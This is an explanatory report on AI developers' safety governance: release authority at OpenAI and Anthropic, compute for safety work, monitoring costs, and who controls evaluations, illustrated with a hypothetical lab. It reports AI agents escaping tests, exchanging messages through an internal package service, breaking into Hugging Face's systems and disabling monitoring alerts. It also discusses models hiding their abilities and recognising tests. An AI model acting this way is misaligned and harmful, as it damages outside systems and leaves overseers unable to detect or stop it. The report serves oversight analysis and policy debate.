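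In both accounts, different senior people lead the work on different risks, but the accounts differ on whether a team still connects those people. This matters for a release decision because somebody has to combine the findings into one judgment. For example, if a model hides its abilities in a biology test, its cyber results are in doubt too. On OpenAI's account, Jain is in a position to notice this. Constantin's original article argued that no single team had the whole picture any more. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing who now prepares the assessments for the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's statement did not mention the group.

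### Anthropic's officer, trust and founders

Anthropic gave one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal role in these decisions. The company committed to appointing this officer in the first version of its safety framework, in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the second version, of October 2024, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The officer also had to make sure the policy had enough resources.

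That is a stronger position than an adviser's. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of its seven co-founders. He held about 242 million of its shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A co-founder can refuse a launch without worrying much about his job. But Kaplan is not financially or managerially independent of the business, and he would partly be judging his own department's work.

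Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current framework, took effect in July. Anthropic describes its internal governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones, but since a rewrite in February the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace. That may well be right, but anyone inside the company who wants to hold back a model now has a weaker rule to cite, because the safeguards that Anthropic considers necessary are no longer an unconditional promise.

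In one of these recommendations, Anthropic says that when AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers should have an internal usage policy that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers cannot easily get around. In its own plan for that stage, Anthropic promises to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of misconduct, including by insiders. This would give somebody the right to see that work, but Anthropic's summary of the plan does not mention a power to stop the chief executive.

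Anthropic's main outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stokel-Walker writes that the trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

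If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they thought unsafe, they could not block the release themselves. They could try to persuade the directors they had appointed, and if that failed, replace them and hope that the new majority would overrule Amodei. This process is slow and a release may be only days away, so the trust probably has more influence over the kind of people who run Anthropic than over any particular model. Even the power to replace directors may be limited. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, together with employees who hold another special class of shares, to overrule the trust.

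The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It is unclear what they can do about a release. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

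Anthropic can reply that its structure protects the people who care most about safety. In its filing, the company warns investors that the arrangement may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Founders with a majority of votes can turn down a profitable launch without fearing a shareholder revolt. The arrangement gives much less protection to an employee or director who thinks the founders are wrong. KSL also reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from normal stock exchange rules to put Dario Amodei's sister and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, on its committee for nominations and corporate governance.

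### Other developers and the framework scores

The other large developers' 2025 frameworks give less detail. Google DeepMind's framework refers decisions to internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. Microsoft's leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates, and Meta's leaves it to a leadership team. xAI planned to assign an owner to each risk. The table compares these arrangements with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. "Undisclosed" marks a power that the published rules do not clearly assign to anyone.

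| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides on release | Who can override the decision | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated alternate | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The same committee, for releases; its power over training and internal deployment is undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2024 policy; unclear in the 2026 prospectus | The board in principle; the trust only by changing directors | Unclear in the prospectus |
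| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal assessors | Internal governance bodies | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft (2025) | Internal assessors | Executive officers or their delegates | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Meta (2025) | Internal assessors | A leadership team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| xAI (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

A systematic comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks had similar results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, quoted the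 text that supported it and explained their reasoning.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 75% on governance if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve. The gap between these two governance scores was the largest in any of the four areas. This suggests that companies could improve their governance without new science, because for most criteria at least one competitor has already written down something better.

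Scores for independent oversight were particularly low. Anthropic received 75% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, received 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. All the others scored zero, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

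These figures measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ, that they scored the presence of a commitment and not its quality, and that scoring involves judgment. A company might have an excellent head of risk whom its framework never mentions. Anthropic's 75% shows that it described its officer well, but not that he has ever refused anything. The scores are better evidence of how few commitments outsiders can hold these companies to than of how safely the companies behave. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

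### What laws and agreements require

Written promises matter more now that governments refer to them. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and signatories must supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, a company should assign separate responsibility for overseeing serious risks, for managing them, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for providing assurance that it is adequate. For example, it can give oversight to a board committee or an independent body, and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. It should also give these people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute.

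This comes close to requiring managerial independence for one senior person. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety does not seem to fit the description of the monitoring executive, although OpenAI could assign that responsibility to somebody else. But the code does not require a company to give the executive a veto or custody of any machines. The term "appropriate" resources is also open to interpretation, so Larch could argue that 6,000 processors were appropriate even in a week when the hacking test needed 8,000. A developer can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

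California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal deployment and describes the governance practices that ensure they follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law lets each company choose who decides, so a developer could apparently comply by writing that its chief executive makes every decision after hearing advice, provided that this is what happens. Developers also have a reason to promise little, since each added promise gives the state another possible reason to fine them. OpenAI's two frameworks look like an example of this, although the company may have just wanted a shorter document for regulators.

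Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI has said it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and it has since given four outside organizations access to its systems. An assessor of this kind gains a useful right to inspect the systems and perhaps to publish findings, but no right to refuse approval.

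None of the three requires a developer to put compute, evaluation infrastructure or shutdown mechanisms under independent control. The European code goes furthest, by calling for both a separate executive and the resources the role needs.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is also using older, more general laws. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's law against unfair business practices and the other for creating a public nuisance. The suit also names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit to which the safety committee belongs.

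Much of the complaint concerns internal control. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", knowing the models were dangerous, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging "deficient safety procedures" and misleading statements to the public. The state also says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though this is not a count of confirmed attacks.

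Bonta also notes in the complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If so, someone with the authority to stop an agent might never have learned that there was a reason to stop it.

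OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. His point about competitors has some merit, since Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. But it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI's own oversight was inadequate.

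No court has ruled on any of this. The state is seeking penalties, the surrender of profits and court-ordered changes to how OpenAI works, which could affect internal control more than anything in SB 53. Neither of its two claims is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, even though Bonta's office negotiated that memorandum and it gave the committee its approval right. The case may therefore end without establishing whether the committee knew about the tests or had the power to stop them.

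## Computing power: how it is divided and how safety work loses it

A committee that can block a release still depends on somebody having tested the model, and tests need processors. Whether a safety team gets those processors depends on a few decisions that executives make each quarter and thousands that the scheduler makes each day, using settings the infrastructure group chose. A promise of compute usually covers only the executives' decisions.

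### From a budget to a running job

Suppose Larch's executives give the safety team 6,000 of the company's 100,000 processors for a quarter, or 546,000 processor-days over 91 days. The infrastructure group enters a quota of 6,000 in the scheduler, which limits how many processors the team's jobs may occupy at once. Each job also has a priority level. Larch gives customer service the highest priority, followed by the main training run, then experiments and safety tests, and finally work that can wait for spare machines.

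When the head of safety submits her hacking test, the scheduler checks her quota and looks for free processors. If it finds too few, the test joins a queue ordered by priority and then by waiting time. If a higher-priority job arrives while the cluster is full, the scheduler can preempt a running lower-priority job and take its processors. The preempted job can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, but it loses any work done since then and has to wait for processors again.

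The safety team can lose part of its share at each of these steps without anyone breaking the promise. The budget may not specify what kind of processor counts. If Larch hands over 6,000 of its oldest processors, which run at a third of the speed of the newest, the team gets the equivalent of 2,000 new ones, and Larch can still report that it delivered 6,000.

A quota normally limits how many processors a team can use but doesn't reserve any for it. Because teams rarely use their whole quotas at the same time, Larch can hand out quotas for 120,000 processors, more than it has. This keeps the machines busy, but in a launch week all the teams want their processors at once, and the scheduler allocates them by priority level. Large jobs wait longest. A test that needs several thousand processors at once can wait for days while small experiments take processors as they become free, unless the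 infrastructure group has set the scheduler to reserve machines for the test.

Preemption can ruin a test while barely showing up in the accounts. Suppose the head of safety starts a test on a Monday that needs 56,000 processor-days, using all 6,000 processors. On Thursday the image tool launches, and the scheduler reassigns 4,000 of them to customers for four days. By the next Monday, when the research group wants to give staff the model, her team has finished 46% of the test instead of the 75% it would have finished without the launch. She lost only 16,000 processor-days, about 3% of her budget for the quarter, and the infrastructure group can give them back during a quiet week next month. Its quarterly report will then show that the safety team received everything Larch promised, although staff will have been using the model for weeks by that time.

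Developers rarely publish their scheduler settings, so outsiders cannot tell how often safety jobs lose machines this way. They know more about one promise that ran into problems at an earlier stage, when executives set the budget.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the compute pledge twice, in different words. In the opening lines, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it spread the 20% "over the next four years" and assigned it to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. A reader could reasonably conclude either that one team would get a fifth of OpenAI's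 machines straight away or that several teams would share an unspecified amount at some point before July 2027.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Ten months later both men had left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for his Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget and never received anything close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, researchers could also request "flex" compute for new projects. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the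 vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

One source said nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% a year for four years, or 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

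Kahn's sources were anonymous, and neither OpenAI nor the two executives answered his questions. But Leike supported them publicly after he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman soon returned, while one said it had been there from the start. They also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation. If so, the team's share was not guaranteed in practice, because it depended on one person's standing with his colleagues.

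The Superalignment team was asking for more computing power than it had, so a lack of ideas does not explain the refusals. The executives' decisions are still partly defensible. A team of 25 might have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's machines, and leaders at a company short of processors routinely refuse good projects. Brockman has said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that it is very hard to sustain two separate branches of models while compute is limited.

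Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's criticism by thanking him and describing an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theory about future ones. OpenAI addressed the pledge later in 2024, in a letter to US senators. It said it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over several years, that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was keeping the commitment.

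The 2023 wording partly supports OpenAI, since the company expected many teams to contribute. But "AI safety" is broader than superintelligence alignment. In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work also counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with compute it would have used anyway.

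On this evidence, the team lost its share of computing power in budget meetings and when its requests were refused. Kahn's sources do not describe other computing jobs displacing the team's, so protection from preemption would probably have made little difference.

### What 20% could mean

The choice between readings matters more when a company is growing quickly. Suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity in the first year of such a pledge and triples it every year. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate OpenAI's growth. The table gives the share of each year's capacity that safety work would receive.

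| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 units |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 units |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 units |

Safety work gets 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The most generous reading is also the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's wording, because "secured to date" ties the pledge to what the company had in July 2023. The other two readings both fit the wording. If "compute" means machines, a fifth of them for four years supplies 20 units every year, but if it means an amount of processing, safety teams get 20 units in total. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could include machines that a company has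 ordered but not yet received.

OpenAI could also have delayed most of the spending, as Kahn's source suggested. With one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, safety work's share of capacity would start at 1% and fall to 0.1% by the third year. The 17 units in the fourth year would be only 0.6% of the fleet.

When Kahn published his report in May 2024, the first year was not yet over. If the pledge was to the team, the first reading implies that the team should by then have been using about 20 units a year, which is hard to reconcile with his account. His account does not contradict the smaller or delayed versions of the pledge. If other teams' work also counts, nobody outside OpenAI can show that the company has broken its pledge, and the company has until July 2027 to fulfill it.

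More recently, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that would help the public follow AI development, including how a developer allocates its compute.

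This figure is more informative than OpenAI's pledge because it has a stated base and period. The base appears to exclude processors that serve customers, so safety work's share of the whole fleet would be smaller than 6%. The figure is the company's own estimate for one week. Anthropic has not promised to keep the share at that level, and a large training run could lower it. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures, which might show whether that week in July was typical.

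OpenAI said in August that it was increasing the compute it uses to understand how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The article gives no figure.

### What monitoring costs

Safety teams need processors for monitoring as well as research, and monitoring may come to use more. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for inference, which means running a model to produce output. A training run also uses compute to adjust the model's weights, so monitoring adds less than 20% to the run's total. If half of the run's compute goes to inference, for example, monitoring adds about 10%.

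OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. This may be one reason the compute used for monitoring varies so much between workloads, since a run that sets off many alerts needs more investigation. According to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the estimate reflects internal research, so it may not apply to customers' use.

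The total cost is likely to rise, because OpenAI has been monitoring more of its models' work. In August it required monitoring for training and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all inference with tools on Astra. By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its frontier models, including every internal deployment with tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

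Staff are also running these models much more. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher by coding-agent use was consuming more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If the 20% rate applied there too, monitoring would cost at least $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 for the one at the 90th percentile.

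Monitoring could consume the safety team's entire allocation at Larch. Once other groups run agents on 30,000 processors, monitoring them at the same rate takes all 6,000 of the team's processors, leaving none for tests or research. The team would still officially have 6% of the fleet. A developer could similarly count monitoring toward a public pledge of safety compute. Monitoring is valuable, but it mostly lets a company keep running its existing systems, whereas the Superalignment team wanted compute to find new methods.

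After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave safety and alignment work temporary priority in the move to its more secure systems. This left little capacity idle, since the machines were going to be assigned to some team anyway, but it gave safety teams no claim on processors after the move.

### Four ways to protect a share

One remedy is a floor, a number of processors that the scheduler may never take from the safety team. A floor of 6,000 would have prevented Larch's image launch from interrupting the hacking test. The drawback is that the machines may stand idle between tests while customers wait. Larch pays for them, but the product and research groups go without them and will object at the next budget meeting. Larch can reduce the waste by lending out idle processors on condition that the safety team can take them back at once. The borrower then risks being interrupted, so the loans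 suit research experiments that save their progress and can resume later, but not customer service, where people are waiting for answers.

A fixed floor becomes a smaller share of the fleet as the company grows. If Larch's fleet triples, 6,000 processors fall from 6% of it to 2%. A share that grows with the fleet would give the team 18,000 instead. This makes sense for work such as testing, because larger models need larger tests. But the team may not have enough engineers or good experiments to use 18,000 processors. The company would then pay for more idle machines, and the head of safety might run pointless jobs so that nobody could call her share excessive. Lending out unused processors would help here too, provided that the company does not treat it as evidence that she needs fewer.

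Theory gives some support for committing early to a share of compute for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules that Gan tested, committing before anyone knew how well the safety technology would work led to only slightly worse results than committing afterward, unless the safety work also advanced capability. In the baseline, safety work done with compute taken from customers comes early relative to customers' own use. Because safety research in the model builds up knowledge that lowers later risk, there is reason to be wary of any pledge that leaves most of the safety compute to the final year.

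Larch could also charge monitoring to the run being monitored, so the head of research would pay for monitoring his agents out of his own budget. The safety team would keep its share for other work, and the money for monitoring would grow automatically with the agents' activity. The head of research would also pay for processors reserved for monitoring that sit idle when his agents stop, which would give him a reason to release them quickly. But he might want the cheapest monitor available, so someone outside his group would have to set the standard it must meet. The head of safety would still need her own processors for the hacking test.

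Giving the safety team custody of the scheduler would be the strongest option. The team would set everyone's quotas and priority levels, and no launch could displace its tests without its consent. Larch would pay for idle machines, but colleagues would blame the safety team for them, and the team would have less goodwill when it needed to refuse a release. Custody also would not have solved the Superalignment team's problem, because executives could still have set a small budget for safety.

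A more limited right would secure much of the same benefit. The infrastructure group could keep running the scheduler but would need the safety team's consent to lower a safety job's priority or reduce the floor. The safety team could read the scheduler's logs to check for changes made without its consent. For Larch, a floor with recallable loans and a separate charge for monitoring looks better than full custody. The floor should rise as the fleet grows, and any cut should need approval from someone other than the executives who want the processors, perhaps a board committee.

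### Moving compute out of capability research

All four remedies take the total computing power for research and products more or less as given. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, wants developers to spend much less on making models more capable. It calls this pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents the group's first ideas for the United States. These ideas were openly tentative and took most of a week to produce.

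A more concrete version followed in November. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that uses 64% of its compute for research and development that improves capabilities, 19% to serve customers, 4% to run programs that check for misuse, and 4% for research with little effect on capabilities, such as safety research. Another 7% is idle, and rounding presumably accounts for the rest. After the reallocation, capability research falls to 19%, serving customers rises to 51%, and misuse checks and safety research rise to 11% each.

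At Larch, safety research would go from 4,000 processors to 11,000, enough for the hacking test with 3,000 to spare. Customers would gain 32,000, which would be enough for the image launch as well. The research group would lose 45,000 and have to shrink its training run drastically. The head of safety would no longer be competing mainly with a product launch, and the head of research would have the most to lose.

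Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term for a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. A rough calculation makes a delay of that size plausible. If a fleet triples in a year, 19% of the new fleet is slightly less than 64% of the old one, so capability research would have about as much compute as a year earlier. This ignores software improvements, which could let researchers do more with the same compute. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to prepare more lasting rules. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

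Companies would have to keep better records before anyone could enforce a cap. Under the proposal, a developer logs each job's owner, processor type and hours used. People and AI systems then classify the jobs, and the developer converts different processors into a common unit so that it cannot pass off old machines as new ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the proposal's website, suggests publishing the results every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them, and the developer would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities.

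Records like these from 2023 would have answered many of the questions about the Superalignment pledge. But the proposed log does not record how long a job waited or whether another job displaced it, so Larch's late hacking test would look the same as one run on time.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any rule for slowing development needs audited records of this kind, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on machines that nobody was watching. Lifland also thinks it is a mistake to delay only large training runs, because researchers could build up unused improvements to their methods in the meantime, and progress could jump when the next run began.

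The hardest part may be deciding what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Integrated safety work often does both. For instance, improving the models that assign rewards in training can make an AI system both better behaved and more useful. Under a cap, such work would have to compete with ordinary capability research for a much smaller pool of computing power, while a separate team's hacking tests would probably not count toward the cap. The proposal may therefore push companies to separate safety from research, even if no one intends that.

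A loose definition is also risky, because research managers would want to relabel their projects as safety work. Dean and Larsen count such misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most. They argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 4% that their hypothetical developer initially spends on safety research.

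Gan's model also leaves doubt about where extra safety compute should come from. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to develop, but people also live longer with the risks at each capability level and wait longer for better models. Which option sacrifices less depends on how much customers would gain after rapid progress ended. In the baseline, early safety work using compute taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also takes compute from capability research improves on these results by at most one percentage point.

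This result is better evidence that safety research should start early than that slowing down is pointless. It seems to count against Larsen and Dean, who would give customers much more compute, but Gan's model leaves little room for the long delay they want because its regulator limits how long any capability can be delayed. The starting probabilities are also assumptions.

Other supporters of pacing want a slowdown only under certain conditions. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes risk thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff from the risky work to other research, or to serving customers and building applications. If the danger never appeared, this would sacrifice less than an unconditional slowdown, but it would require measuring the risk reliably and in time.

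Opponents of any such limit usually cite competition from rival countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow so closely. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its processors falls behind by less than the share suggests. On that reasoning, restricting American companies' compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

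## Evaluation systems: who runs the tests

Even with 8,000 processors reserved for her week, Larch's head of safety still needs a version of the model to test, a secure place to run it, and graders and logs she can trust. The research group has the model and the infrastructure group runs the machines, so both can affect the result before she measures anything.

### One test from request to decision

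An evaluator begins by asking the research group for a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The group can delay, send an old checkpoint, or send one whose safeguards are still on. A filter that blocks hacking requests makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore runs ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, without the filters it uses in its products.

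The age of the checkpoint matters too. Testers have time to examine an early checkpoint thoroughly, but the model may improve afterward. The final version may reach them only days before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), in a survey of developers' safety practices, that it had given outside testers both early and final versions of o3. If the safety team had custody of the checkpoints, the training software would copy each one to the team's own storage, and the head of safety would choose which to test.

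Whoever runs the test environment decides which tools, files and network connections the model gets. A capable model may fail a test because a tool is missing, or escape through a network connection it should not have had. Such faults are easy to miss. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task that depended on linked files the agent could not open. If the head of safety had custody of the test environment, she could fix a fault like this without waiting for the infrastructure group, but she would also be responsible for containing the model.

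The number of attempts is the easiest thing to cut during a test run. Suppose the model can complete a particular attack one time in ten. The chance of seeing at least one success is 88% with 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰), but 41% with five. If the infrastructure group takes back processors partway through the run, the model may look safer even though nobody has altered a result. A team that controls the machines can finish the attempts it planned, though it may still cut some itself to meet a deadline.

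A grader then turns each attempt into a score. Whoever controls the grader can change what counts, such as by giving no credit for an attack that completes nine steps out of ten. If the research group also holds the test questions, it may train the model on them, deliberately or not, and the score will partly measure memorization. Independent custody is especially useful at this step because keeping questions and graders secret costs little and needs few engineers.

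The logs record what the model did and, where the developer saves it, the model's written reasoning. Whoever holds the logs can restrict, shorten or delete them. The safety team should have copies that neither the model nor the research group can edit, but somebody also has to read them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave agents' logs to investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

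Even an accurate score can mislead, because a model may recognize that it is in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Results like these are open to argument, and whoever writes the summary can strongly influence how they are interpreted. If the head of safety has custody of the evaluation systems, she would write that summary. She should still ask the research group for a written reply, since its members may know the model well enough to spot a mistake.

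Finally, the report goes to whoever makes the decision. Controlling the evaluation system does not give the safety team a vote in that decision, and the chief executive can decide before the report is ready.

### Testers who ran short of time

The best-known complaint about shortened testing dates from April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. METR said it had less time to test them than it had for an earlier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the models could score higher with more elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Nobody has shown that a longer test would have changed the release, but a hurried test is more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them, which tends to favor release.

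Access has improved since then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release, which removes some of the pressure of a launch date. METR still needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

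Testing just before release can also be too late, since the danger may come earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, but an outsider can learn little from a checkpoint alone about the company's monitoring or how its staff respond to an alert, which were the weak points in July 2026.

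### Who was responsible before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI ran the evaluation in its own research environment, a shared system that supplied isolated machines for both training and testing. It also hosted the software-package service that the agents misused. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 does not name the team that ran the environment or the team that ran the service. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), the company never intended to release. A safety team with a veto over releases would therefore have had no occasion to use that veto.

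In late May, an unnamed internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service and agents reaching the internet without permission. The responders who traced a security alert to the evaluation on June 27 also noticed the messages, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test.

After the package service crashed on July 4, responders found evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message exchange or understand its significance, though their own responders had identified it more than a week earlier.

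The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI realized that its own agents were involved only after another internal alert on July 19 and a day of investigation.

The warnings had reached people with different jobs. In July the responders dealt with the immediate problem, a compromised server, which was working again within days. OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in the coding agents its staff used, and much less in research workloads. The monitoring also failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The type of test may have made things worse, because people expect a hacking evaluation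 to set off security alerts.

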